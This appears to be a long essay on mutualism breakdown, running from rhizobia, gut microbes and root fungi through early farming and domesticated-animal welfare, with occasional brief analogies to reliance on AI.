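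Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, returned to the same long-term experiment after 33 years of fertilizer. This time they gave clover seedlings whole soil communities instead of selected bacteria, and added no nitrogen. Seedlings with soil from the fertilized plots grew 55 percent less.

This was partly because clover's main partner had become scarce. Its abundance relative to its close relatives was about a third as high in fertilized soil as in unfertilized soil, and seedlings were less likely to form nodules where it was rare. The bacteria in the nodules were also worse partners. Rhizobia carry their genes for symbiosis on plasmids, pieces of DNA that can pass from one bacterium to another, and a plasmid that makes its host a poor partner was more than 28 times as common in nodules from fertilized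 soil.

Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to the scarcity of partners and half to their evolution, but this split is uncertain. The estimated effect of scarcity was larger, at 0.44 standard deviations compared with 0.25 for evolution, but the difference could have arisen by chance. The evolutionary effect also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

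It is also unclear why the bacteria evolved this way. The soybean experiments showed that legumes can sanction rhizobia that supply no nitrogen, and *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites models in which such sanctions keep the bacteria helpful even in rich soil. Those models assume that plants with another source of nitrogen can still detect and punish slightly inferior strains, but few studies have reported plants doing this. GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* points out that fertilizer also leaves less light and fewer legumes, either of which could weaken selection for helpful bacteria.

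Clover may not suffer from poor bacterial partners as long as it is fertilized. The loss becomes visible when a plant needs the bacteria again, as the greenhouse seedlings did.

Extra nutrients also immediately change which partner benefits. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combined the results of many studies on land and in the sea. Almost everywhere, added nutrients helped the partner that photosynthesizes at the other's expense. Plants gained while their root fungi lost, and the algae inside corals gained while the corals lost. In each pair, the partner that lost had been supplying nutrients that the other could now get elsewhere.

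### What people and gut microbes supply

The gut microbiota is the community of microbes that lives in the intestine. *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash* (Foster, Schluter and colleagues, 2017) reviews how these microbes benefit their host. Gut bacteria digest carbohydrates that people cannot, and release butyrate, a fatty acid that feeds the cells lining the colon and reduces inflammation. They also keep out many harmful bacteria and help the immune system develop. The host provides warmth, fairly stable conditions and food, including sugars attached to the mucus that lines the gut. Breast milk contains large amounts of sugars that babies cannot digest but their bacteria can.

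The benefit of gut microbes to people is well documented. Whether the microbes benefit is less clear, as with the algae inside *Paramecium*, but Foster and colleagues think many of them probably do better in the gut than elsewhere.

In most gut bacteria, natural selection does little to favor helping the host. In a simulation that Foster and colleagues describe, a strain that divided slightly more slowly because it made a nutrient for its host lost out within days to a competitor that grew just 1 percent faster. The helpful strain might eventually make the host healthier, but it would be gone long before that made a difference.

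Foster and colleagues conclude that most of the benefits began as by-products. Butyrate is a waste product that bacteria also release outside animals. Bacteria that exclude harmful newcomers are defending their own food and space. Such benefits continue only as long as what helps the bacterium also happens to help the host.

### How the host restrains its microbes

A single host can influence its whole microbiota and benefits greatly if the microbes are helpful. Foster and colleagues therefore expect selection to act mainly on the host's ability to control them.

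The host can limit which microbes enter. People avoid rancid food, and stomach acid kills many of the microbes they swallow. Inside the gut, mucus and antimicrobial proteins keep bacteria away from the intestinal wall. Receptors in the wall recognize common bacterial molecules and trigger the strongest response when bacteria break through it. The body then repairs the tissue and releases substances that kill microbes. Cells also detect damage from bacterial toxins, whichever species made them.

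Hosts can reward microbes as well. The sugars in mucus favour bacteria with the enzymes to digest complex carbohydrates, and antibodies may help some useful strains stay in place. Foster and colleagues suggest that the gut might even respond to a lack of butyrate by changing conditions until butyrate producers recover, but this is speculation.

*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks in the human gut microbiome* (Good and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes how gut bacteria can evolve within one person's lifetime. A host that recognized microbes only by identity could therefore miss a familiar strain that had become harmful. Responding to what a microbe does avoids this problem. Similarly, an update can change how an AI system behaves after it has passed its tests, which is a reason to keep testing it after release.

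These controls are much looser than a legume's control over a single nodule. Some strains of *Salmonella* even thrive in the inflammation that should suppress them.

### Antibiotics and missing fibre

*Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that some healthy people carry without symptoms. Other gut bacteria compete with it for food and convert bile acids into forms that slow its growth. Antibiotics can kill many of these competitors, but *C. difficile* survives as resistant spores. It then multiplies and releases toxins that cause diarrhoea and sometimes fatal inflammation of the colon. Patients who do not already carry it can pick up spores in hospital.

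*C. difficile* does not have to evolve to cause an infection after antibiotics, since the drug has removed the gut bacteria that kept it in check. Doctors can often stop repeated infections by transferring gut microbes from a healthy donor, which is good evidence that the missing microbes had been protecting the patient. The mutualism that failed was between the patient and those microbes, and *C. difficile* itself was probably never a mutualist.

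A change in diet can make useful gut bacteria harmful to their host. *Host/microbiota interactions in health and diseases* describes an experiment by Desai and colleagues on mice that carried a small, known set of gut bacteria. Without fibre in the diet, the community shifted toward bacteria that feed on mucus. One of these was *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron*, a common human gut bacterium that also digests complex carbohydrates from food. The mucus layer wore away, and a harmful bacterium could then colonize the gut wall.

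This kind of damage can stay hidden. In *Deprivation of dietary fiber in specific-pathogen-free mice promotes susceptibility*, mice with a more complex microbiota ate a fibre-free diet for 36 to 40 days. They lost no weight and seemed normal, but were more susceptible to infection. Fibre also affects recovery from antibiotics. *Evolution of bacteria in the human gut in response to changing environments* reports a study in which mice on a normal diet soon regained their earlier gut communities after antibiotics, while mice without fibre did not.

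### Low-fibre diets across generations

A change in conditions can also eliminate partners permanently. Sonnenburg, Smits and colleagues (2016), in *Diet-induced extinctions in the gut microbiota compound over generations*, gave mice human gut microbes and tracked about 200 types of bacteria in them. Five mice ate a high-fibre diet throughout, while another five switched to a low-fibre diet for seven weeks and then switched back.

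On the low-fibre diet, 60 percent of the bacterial types became at least four times rarer, compared with 11 percent in the control group. Weeks after the fibre returned, 33 percent were still that much rarer. *Temporary dietary fiber depletion prompts rapid and lasting gut microbiota restructuring* (Rous, Cadiou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. The mice's damaged gut barrier recovered on a normal diet, but they still had fewer kinds of bacteria.

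Sonnenburg and colleagues then bred the mice for several generations, feeding pups the same diet as their parents. After each low-fibre generation had raised its young, the researchers returned the parents to the high-fibre diet to see which bacteria would recover. Fewer recovered with each generation. By the fourth, 141 of the original 208 types remained undetectable after weeks of high-fibre food.

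Types that were rare in the parents were less likely to reach the pups. Vertical transmission can favour helpful partners only while parents carry enough of them to pass on.

The researchers had to replace the bacteria as well as the fibre to restore the community. They gave three fourth-generation mice a high-fibre diet and gut microbes from the control group. Within ten days the diversity and composition of their microbiota were indistinguishable from those of the controls. Three similar mice that received only the diet recovered none of the missing types.

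The experiment measured which bacteria survived, not how healthy the mice were, and the two can vary independently. *Industrialized human gut microbiota increases CD8+ T cells and mucus thickness* reports that a low-fibre diet raised body fat and worsened blood sugar responses in mice whether their microbes came from donors in Thailand or the United States. Some of the harm may therefore come from the diet itself. Laboratory mice also live in isolation, whereas people can regain lost microbes from one another.

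### How often mutualisms break down

Biologists disagree about how close mutualisms are to failure. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) argues that rapid environmental change puts them at risk, and that one failure could endanger other species because mutualists share a common fate. It distinguishes three outcomes: a partner may become harmful, a species may switch to a new partner, or it may manage without one. Megan Frederickson's *Mutualisms Are Not on the Verge of Breakdown* (2017) takes the opposite view.

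Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as breakdown. Partners that provide little benefit are common, but *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) reviewed the evidence on cheating and found very little data showing that such partners gain fitness by providing less. Without that gain, they will not spread at the expense of better partners.

Evolutionary family trees indicate how often the breakdown of a mutualism has lasted. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis*, Sachs, Skophammer and Regus found that mutualisms between bacteria and their hosts had broken down many times. But these breakdowns include cases where the bacteria went back to living without a host, and few cases are known of helpful bacteria reverting to parasitism. The family trees that Sørensen and colleagues cite suggest that parasites become helpful partners more often than the reverse.

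The most detailed count of mutualism breakdowns concerns plants and their root fungi. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) placed 3,736 plant species on a family tree and inferred which ancestors had lived with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, the most widespread kind. The partnership has lasted more than 350 million years in most lineages, but plants have abandoned it completely about 25 times.

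Nearly all of the lasting losses occurred in plants that had another way to get nutrients. Some had formed partnerships with different fungi or with nitrogen-fixing bacteria, while others had become carnivores or parasites or had evolved dense clusters of fine roots. The alternative evolved before the loss in some cases and after it in others. Some plants have neither the fungi nor an alternative, but all of these lineages arose within the past 30 million years, which suggests that this condition does not last. The main results held even when Werner and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the records were wrong.

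Like genomes, these family trees undercount failures that ended in extinction. They also show when partners separated but not when one began to harm the other. Field studies have the opposite bias because ecologists often choose places where conditions have changed. Temporary harm may therefore be common even if few mutualists evolve into lasting parasites.

On the Chinese island of Hainan, one moth species cheats in a mutualism between trees and their pollinators. Several related moths pollinate the tree *Glochidion sphaerogynum* or its relatives, and their larvae eat some of the resulting seeds. *Multiple Coexisting Species and the First Known Case of a Cheater* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 1,000 hours of observations of moths on these trees. Females of the most common species, *Epicephala domina*, collected pollen, laid their eggs in a flower and then pollinated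 it. Females of *E. impolliniferens* laid eggs without pollinating. They carried no pollen and lacked the tiny hairs that hold pollen on their relatives' mouthparts.

A family tree of 40 species placed *E. impolliniferens* among the pollinators, so its ancestors probably pollinated too. Wang and colleagues did not find out why the species stopped. Its larvae still need seeds, but *E. domina* pollinates the same trees, and *E. impolliniferens* inspects flowers before laying, perhaps to find ones that already have pollen. The cheat has not taken over. It made up 11 percent of the 705 adult moths that the researchers reared from the fruit, and *E. domina* made up the other 89 percent.

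### When a partner's help loses its value

In several of these cases, trouble began when one partner no longer needed the other's help or could get it elsewhere. Acacias behind fences had no browsers to repel, and fertilized clover could get nitrogen without its bacteria. The plants that permanently abandoned their fungi had other ways to get nutrients. The cheating moth may also fit this pattern if a second species pollinates the plant.

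The gut cases started differently, because nothing had replaced the microbes' services. An antibiotic killed helpful bacteria, or the host stopped supplying their food. But like the ants behind the fences, the bacteria without fibre received less from their host and then took more from it. The bacteria ate mucus, and the ants tended insects that drink sap. Reducing what a partner receives can therefore harm the host more than losing the partner's help.

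People who supply AI developers with writing, ratings of AI answers and skilled work could also lose their value as partners if AI systems could provide these equally well. The plant record suggests that a long partnership gives only limited protection against this. Some plant lineages lost their fungi after many millions of years together, and the losses lasted where the plants had a working substitute.

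## Skeletal and population evidence: early farming

Most of the plants that abandoned their root fungi had another way to get nutrients. Early farmers could likewise go back to hunting and gathering, but they gradually lost that option. Farming arose independently in perhaps a dozen places, beginning about 11,500 years ago, and over many generations people came to depend on a few crops. Archaeologists call the period of the first farmers the Neolithic.

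### How cereals came to need people

When wild wheat and barley ripen, the ears break apart and the grains fall to the ground, where they can sprout. A few plants have a mutation that keeps the grains on the stalk, so they leave few offspring in the wild. But a person who cuts ripe ears gathers most of the grain from these plants and loses much of the grain from the others. If people sow part of the harvest, the mutation spreads.

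Suppose that 1 percent of plants hold their grain, and that harvesters collect 90 percent of the grain from these plants but only 30 percent from the rest. If people sow only what they harvest, the ratio of holding plants to shedding plants triples every year. After five years, about 70 percent of plants hold their grain, and the crop depends on people to spread its seed.

*Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (Bowles, 2011) cites an estimate that a wild cereal could become fully domesticated in fewer than ten human generations, but domestication was usually much slower. The paper also cites evidence that rice in China took as long as 5,000 years. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* describes the hypothesis that people in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East cultivated cereals while signs of domestication were still rare or absent.

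Harvesting methods may explain part of the delay. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that people there cut only some of their cereals with sickles. They could also have plucked the ears by hand, pulled up whole plants or beaten the grain into containers. Beating collects the loosest grains, so sowing them would favour plants that shed their seed.

*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the transition to farming as a series of small steps, each giving people slightly more control over their food, without anyone having to intend the final result. The crops also became more useful. Bowles reports that 46 percent of the harvest from a stand of wild einkorn wheat was edible, compared with 76 percent for modern domesticated einkorn. The Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *New Special Issue in Philosophical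 Transactions of the Royal Society B* (2025) describes the largest database of cereal grain measurements so far, which indicates that grains grew larger independently in several parts of Eurasia.

### Whether plants exploited people

In *Nature's Greatest Success: How Plants Evolved to Exploit Humanity* (2025), the archaeobotanist Robert Spengler argues that people started domestication without planning to, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Upcoming Book Nature's Greatest Success Presents New Paradigm of Domestication* (2025). He compares early villages to islands, because people kept plants and animals nearby and away from the species that ate them. Crops and livestock then evolved larger seeds, calmer behaviour and weaker defences, as species isolated on islands often do.

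In this view, plants "exploited" people in the sense that plants left more descendants if their traits led people to protect and sow them. Wheat now grows on every continent except Antarctica. Farming populations grew too, so wheat's spread does not make it a parasite. If the partnership caused that population growth, it was a mutualism, even if farmers had worse lives than their ancestors.

### Signs of poorer health

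In 1984 Mark Cohen and George Armelagos edited *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of regional studies of skeletons from before and after the start of farming. Research of this kind linked farming to shorter adults and more signs of disease in bones. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies have mostly found the same, although in a few, height did not fall or even rose slightly for a short time.

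Some signs of childhood illness and hunger last into adulthood. Tooth enamel forms poorly while a child is ill or starving, which leaves bands of thin enamel. Infection or malnutrition can also make the skull bone porous. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites research in the Nile Basin showing that the frequency of enamel defects rose from about 40 to 70 percent when farming began. Another study it cites found a frequency of about 40 percent in Nubia several thousand years later.

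Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, risked famine when a harvest failed, and lived closer together, so infections spread more easily. In New Scientist (2011), Bowles pointed out that crowding and contact with animals could have made farmers ill even if farming was a good way to produce food. More food would not necessarily have made them healthier. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* notes that crops take a lot of work to process, and that child malnutrition among present-day subsistence farmers is among the highest of any human population.

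Height is harder to interpret because it is strongly inherited, and farming often arrived with new people. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers* reports that farmers from the Aegean and western Anatolia began spreading into Europe about 8,600 years ago. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* inferred from DNA that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply with the arrival of farming. Early European farmers may therefore have been short partly because of their ancestry.

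Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of inheritance and childhood conditions on height. For each of 167 ancient Europeans, they estimated adult height from the skeleton and compared it with the height predicted from the person's DNA. After accounting for these predictions, Neolithic people were on average 3.82 centimetres shorter than people from before farming. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 percent of the time.

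When the researchers also allowed for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, which chance could produce about 12 percent of the time. This correction may go too far, because ancestry and the DNA prediction partly measure the same thing. But the prediction was weak, accounting for only about 4 percent of the variation in height among the 160 people in Marciniak and colleagues' 2021 preprint. Only 24 of these people had lived before farming. The study therefore supports the claim that early farmers grew less well, but does not establish how large the effect was.

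### The osteological paradox

A skeleton with signs of disease may belong to someone healthy enough to survive it. Bones and teeth take time to show damage, so a child who dies quickly may leave a normal-looking skeleton. *Frailty or resilience* credits James Wood and colleagues with describing this problem, called the osteological paradox.

In a hypothetical case, an illness strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 60 die before the illness marks their teeth, and 40 recover with enamel defects. In the second, 20 die before their teeth are marked, and 80 recover with defects. Once all 200 people have died, 40 percent of the skeletons from the first village have defects, compared with 80 percent from the second, even though twice as many children in the second village survived the illness.

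Skeletons in a cemetery are also a biased sample of the living population. As *From Optimism to Opportunity* explains, the frailest people of any age are the most likely to die, so they are overrepresented among the skeletons of that age. The problem affects height too, because the average adult would become shorter if stunted children who would once have died began to survive.

Researchers can measure health directly in living people, which can help them interpret skeletal lesions. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) found that these lesions predicted markers of immune function in adults. But an increase in lesions could still mean either that more children fell ill or that more sick children survived.

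### More births and more deaths

Cemeteries also contain evidence about birth rates. When women have more children, children make up a larger share of the living and therefore of the dead, even if each child's risk of dying stays the same. Bocquet-Appel (2011), in *When the World's Population Took Off*, reports that the share of young skeletons rose abruptly when people switched from foraging to farming, reflecting an estimated increase of about two births per woman.

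Another article by Bocquet-Appel, *The agricultural demographic transition during and after the agriculture inventions*, draws on data from 200 cemeteries and attributes the rise to a change in how much energy mothers had available. Settled women carried their children less and weaned them earlier. According to Live Science's *Ancient Skeletons Reveal First Baby Boom*, nomadic women often breastfed until a child was three or four, which delayed the next pregnancy, while farming women breastfed for only one or two years.

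Two more births per woman would have caused enormous growth if children had survived as well as before. Suppose foraging women had five births each and two of the children reached adulthood, which keeps a population steady. With seven births and the same survival rate, 2.8 children per woman would reach adulthood. In 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, the population would grow roughly 700,000-fold.

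Early farming populations grew slowly, so in this example only slightly more than two of the seven children would have reached adulthood on average. Nearly five children per woman would have died, compared with three before farming. These birth numbers are invented, but whenever births rise a lot and the population grows little, many more people must be dying early, whether from constant illness or occasional disasters. Fitness can therefore rise slightly while many more parents lose children.

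Page, Viguier and colleagues (2016), in *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers suggest adaptive mechanism for the Neolithic expansion*, observed a similar pattern among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines whose camps differ in how settled they are and how much they farm. Blood tests on 345 people showed that viral and worm infections were more common in settled camps, where more children also died. Yet settled women had more children and higher overall reproductive success. Farming had the same positive effect on both.

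Because the researchers studied living people, these results avoid the osteological paradox. But nobody assigned families to settle or keep moving, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The Agta also live near a much larger farming society, with its markets and diseases. The study shows that settling can coincide with worse health and more surviving children, but not that it did so everywhere in the Neolithic.

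Evidence from prehistoric skeletons fits this pattern in at least one region. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found smaller bodies and growing populations among early farmers in the central Mediterranean. It suggests that their bodies used less energy for growth and more for reproduction. Fighting infections could also have left less energy for growth.

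### Why foragers began to farm

Farming produced more food per hectare than foraging, but probably not more per hour of work. Bowles compared recent foragers with recent peoples who grew cereals using hand tools, accounting for processing time and storage losses. Cultivation yielded an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour and foraging 1,662. After adjustments for the risk of bad harvests and the wait for food, cultivation yielded just under 60 percent as much as foraging.

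The first farmers may have done even worse. They had no metal tools, and their crops were less productive than modern ones. Recent foragers often live on poorer land than prehistoric foragers did. Recent farmers may also have less land than early farmers did, and Bowles corrected for this. But the comparison included only five foraging populations (Bowles and Choi 2016, *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution*).

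A little farming could still have been worthwhile. Suppose a family has three wild foods that yield 3,000, 1,500 and 700 kilocalories per hour, and a crop that yields 1,000. It gains by growing the crop instead of gathering the poorest wild food. But it loses 500 kilocalories for every hour it moves from the second food to the crop. This explains why foragers might keep gardens but not why they would become full-time farmers.

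Sharing rules were another obstacle. If a crop is worth 10 units of food and takes 4 units of effort to grow, a farmer who keeps it all gains 6, but one who has to share it equally among 20 people keeps half a unit and loses 3.5. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) describes two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, who planted rice about half a century ago. Other members of their group harvested it and felt obliged to share it with everyone, and the two men gave up farming.

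Bowles and Choi propose that property rights came before farming. People who lived year-round at sites with plentiful wild food could already own houses and stores. At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, fishing families probably owned their nets and other gear before they grew crops. Owners could mark off and defend a field much more easily than a herd of wild animals. Farming could therefore have benefited these people by preventing quarrels, even if it produced less food per hour of work.

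Property rights work only if enough neighbours respect them, so one family could not introduce them alone. This could explain why farming arose so rarely, even though foragers knew that plants grow from seeds. But property rights did not always lead to farming. Native Californians had well-established rights to boats, stores and fishing gear but did not farm before Europeans arrived.

Bowles and Choi's evidence comes mostly from southwestern Asia, and they cannot rule out that early farming was more productive than foraging. In their model, new property rules spread after enough people happen to adopt them at the same time. Waiting for this to happen by chance could take far too long in a village of 100 families, so people there may have agreed on the rules.

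### How the way back closed

Early farmers could sometimes return to foraging. At Ohalo II, in what is now Israel, people cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago but apparently stopped, and archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next 8,000 years. *Spread of the cycles* describes how this could happen. Foraging is the better option when the population is small. As the population grows, wild food becomes harder to find, while farming yields stay fairly steady as long as there is spare land. If the population shrinks again, foraging can regain its advantage.

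Returning to foraging became much harder once farming had increased the population. Bowles and Choi (2016) cite an estimate that one hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed. Foragers used about 6,000 hectares for the same number of people. Farming 1 percent of that land could feed about 40 families, but the full 6,000 hectares could support only about one of them by foraging, so they could not all go back to it.

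This kind of dependence can be attractive to each household but hard for them to reverse collectively. A household that farmed more could feed more children or keep up with its neighbours. But as every household farmed more, the population grew beyond what wild food could support. Most people would then have starved if everyone had returned to foraging, even if they all preferred that way of life.

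Population growth better explains why people kept farming than why they started. Bowles and Choi (2019) report that the first farming, in the Levant, followed almost eight centuries of stable or falling population. In Europe and North America, populations had declined for even longer before farming began.

Competition between groups also spread farming. Farmers had more children than foragers, outnumbered them and could take their land. Bowles suggests farmers may also have armed themselves more heavily because raiders could steal their grain and animals. In Europe, where farming spread largely through migration, many foragers never had the chance to choose between farming and foraging. The spread of farming is therefore weak evidence that people preferred it.

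Living standards eventually improved. Relative to the heights predicted from their DNA, people in Marciniak and colleagues' study were taller than Neolithic people by 1.95 centimetres in the Copper Age, 2.70 in the Bronze Age and 3.27 in the Iron Age. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 adult skeletons from central and southeastern Europe, describes impaired growth among early farmers and a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations.

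Many people today live much longer than early farmers or foragers did, and the cities, science and medicine that made this possible depend on farming. Whether farming made people better off therefore depends on which generations we compare, because these later benefits did not help the children who died in Neolithic villages.

### Competition and lost alternatives in AI adoption

The competitive part of this history could also apply to AI. If translators have to use AI to keep up with competitors, the technology could spread among them without making their work better or more pleasant.

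People become trapped only if the alternative also disappears. This could happen if employers stopped training people to work without AI, or if organizations took on more work than people could do without it. A hospital that used AI to treat twice as many patients with the same staff would resemble the valley with 40 farming families. Without AI, its staff might still be able to care for the original number of patients, but not twice as many.

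Researchers can test whether this is happening, for example by measuring how long an organization can operate without AI and how much it would cost to restore the old way of working. If the main obstacle is a lack of trained staff, an organization could recover within years, whereas a farming population could not return to foraging without losing most of its members. People can also see the risk in advance and pay to keep alternatives available, although competition would make this harder for any one company.

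The evidence that farming harmed health does not apply to AI. Early farmers suffered from infections, failed harvests and narrow diets, none of which AI directly causes. Finding out whether relying on AI makes people's lives worse requires evidence from the people who use it.

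## Numbers and welfare of domesticated animals

Early farmers became more numerous, but many were less healthy than foragers. The contrast between growing numbers and poor welfare is much greater in farm animals.

### How many animals there are

Biomass, the combined weight of all living members of a group, lets researchers compare animals of very different sizes. Livestock and pets make up 59 percent of the world's mammal biomass, people 36 percent, and wild mammals, including whales, 5 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The estimates come from *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023) by Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues. Scientific American's *All of humanity weighs six times as much as all wild mammals* reports that cattle weigh about 420 million tonnes in total and people about 390 million. The world's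 dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

Where anyone has managed to count the wild relatives of these animals, there are far fewer of them:

| Domesticated animal | Approximate number alive | Wild relative |
|---|---|---|
| Poultry, mostly chickens | 27 billion | Red junglefowl: no reliable count |
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | Aurochs: extinct since 1627 |
| Dogs | 0.7 to 1 billion | Grey wolf: 200,000 to 250,000 |
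| Cats | 600 million | Wildcat: no reliable count |
| Horses | 60 million | Przewalski's horse: a few thousand |

Greenspoon and colleagues estimated biomass by multiplying the number of animals in each group by an average weight. Livestock numbers came from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). According to Our World in Data, the FAO uses national counts of the animals present near the start of the year and fills gaps with its own estimates.

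Pet numbers are much less certain. The study's figure of 987 million dogs assumes one dog for every 2.9 people in rural China, and the dogs estimated this way make up about a quarter of the total. Even for the United States, two sources cited in *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets* imply cat populations of 61 million and 120 million.

The researchers had population totals for only about 6 percent of wild land mammal species and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. Those totals still covered about half of the biomass, according to the Weizmann Institute, where several of the researchers work. Santini and colleagues instead extrapolated from local population densities and reached 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) objected in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85 percent of this weight came from ten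 species and that the method gave unreasonably large populations. Even 55 million tonnes would be only a seventh of the weight of humanity.

Poultry weigh about 30 million tonnes in total, while wild birds weigh an estimated 5 million or 24 million tonnes, depending on the method used. No one knows whether poultry also outnumber wild birds. *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens* compares the 70 billion poultry that people slaughter each year with about 50 billion wild birds, but the research behind an estimate of that size gave a range of 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion wild birds.

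Counts of living animals also don't show how quickly the animals are replaced. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, and most were chickens only a few weeks old. A shed that holds 20,000 chickens for six weeks at a time, with a week for cleaning between flocks, produces about 150,000 a year. If the birds grew to the same weight in three weeks, the shed would produce about 260,000 a year while still holding 20,000 at a time.

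Farmers slaughter broilers, the chickens they raise for meat, before the birds are old enough to breed, and separate parent flocks produce the next generation. Almost every broiler therefore has an evolutionary fitness of zero, even though the broiler lineage has spread enormously.

### What faster growth did to broilers

Most farm animals live on factory farms, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023). Broiler chickens are the most numerous farmed land animals, and researchers have measured the effects of breeding on them unusually well. Havenstein and colleagues compared a commercial broiler of 2001 with a line that preserved the genetics of 1957. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* reports that at 42 days the modern birds weighed about 2.67 kilograms and the older line 0.54. The modern birds reached 1.8 kilograms in 32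 days, while the older line took more than 100. Havenstein's group attributed 85 to 90 percent of the change in growth to breeding and the rest to better feed.

Broiler chickens' lives became shorter as their growth sped up. *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* reports that broilers reached market weight at 10 to 12 weeks in the 1950s, 6 to 7 weeks by the 1990s and 5 to 6 weeks today. A chicken can live for more than five years. Breast muscle at five weeks also rose from about 9 percent of body weight to nearly 18 percent. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) argues that the modern broiler differs enough from earlier chickens to serve as a marker of human influence on life on Earth.

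Broiler chickens' muscles have outgrown the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, this can lead to ascites, in which the heart struggles and fluid collects in the belly. Fast growth doesn't inevitably cause heart failure, but ascites is worst at high altitude, where birds get less oxygen from each breath.

Leg disorders are more common. In a survey of British flocks published in 2008, Toby Knowles and colleagues had observers score the walking of about 51,000 birds at around 40 days old. More than 27 percent walked poorly, and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. Breeding companies also select for stronger legs, so the figures may have changed since.

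In 2000, Danbury and colleagues tested whether lame broilers are in pain by offering birds two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate a larger share of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the share rose with the severity of the lameness. This is good evidence that lameness hurts, because the birds had no other obvious reason to prefer the drug.

The parents of broilers carry the same genes for rapid growth, and would become too heavy to breed well if they ate as much as they wanted. Producers therefore limit their feed, so the few birds in the lineage that reproduce are hungry for much of their lives. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes feed restriction increasing and body fat falling by about half over 30 years.

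### Measuring hours in pain

In 2022 Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso of the Welfare Footprint Project, a research group, estimated how long broilers spend in pain. For each source of suffering, such as lameness or heart disease, they estimated what share of birds it affects, how long the pain lasts and how intense it is. They sorted pain into four levels: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. Disabling pain takes up most of an animal's attention and prevents it from enjoying anything.

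They then estimated that switching from ordinary broilers to slower-growing breeds under better conditions would spare each bird 33 hours of disabling pain, with a plausible range of 13 to 53. It would also spare an estimated 79 hours of hurtful pain, but the range ran from 260 hours spared to 99 hours added. One reason for the uncertainty is that slower-growing birds live longer and so have more time to suffer. If a fast-growing bird is in pain for 30 percent of a 35-day life, and a slower-growing bird for 20 percent of a 56-day life, the slower-growing bird has less pain per day but slightly more in total, at 11.2 days compared with 10.5.

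These estimates depend on chickens feeling pain and on observers being able to judge its intensity from behaviour, injuries and responses to painkillers. Adding the hours treats an hour in one bird as equal to an hour in another. The method does not specify how many hours of hurtful pain are as bad as one hour of disabling pain, and the totals leave out anything a bird enjoys. The method is more useful for comparing two ways of raising chickens than for deciding whether a chicken's life is worth living.

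### The argument that dogs did well

In 2026 many people shared a social media post that used dogs to argue for optimism about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), whose title asks whether AI will domesticate people as people domesticated dogs, gives the post in Chinese. The post argues that dogs stumbled on their own superintelligence, in humans, about 20,000 years ago. They now live among wonders and beings they cannot understand, and those beings meet all their needs. The post concludes that things turned out well for dogs, because there are about a billion of them, most are fairly happy and hardly any have to work.

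The comparison is older than the post. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, the founder of information theory imagined a time when people would be to robots "what dogs are to humans". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes encountering a similar view in San Francisco, where many people regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One employee of a large AI company did not want that future, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

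The post is right about the number of dogs, but that number is not evidence that they are happy. Most dogs live outside direct human control, so they are not pets in the sense the post suggests, though some of them have owners. *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets* cites an estimate that people keep 471 million dogs. If that estimate is right, more than 200 million owned dogs must roam.

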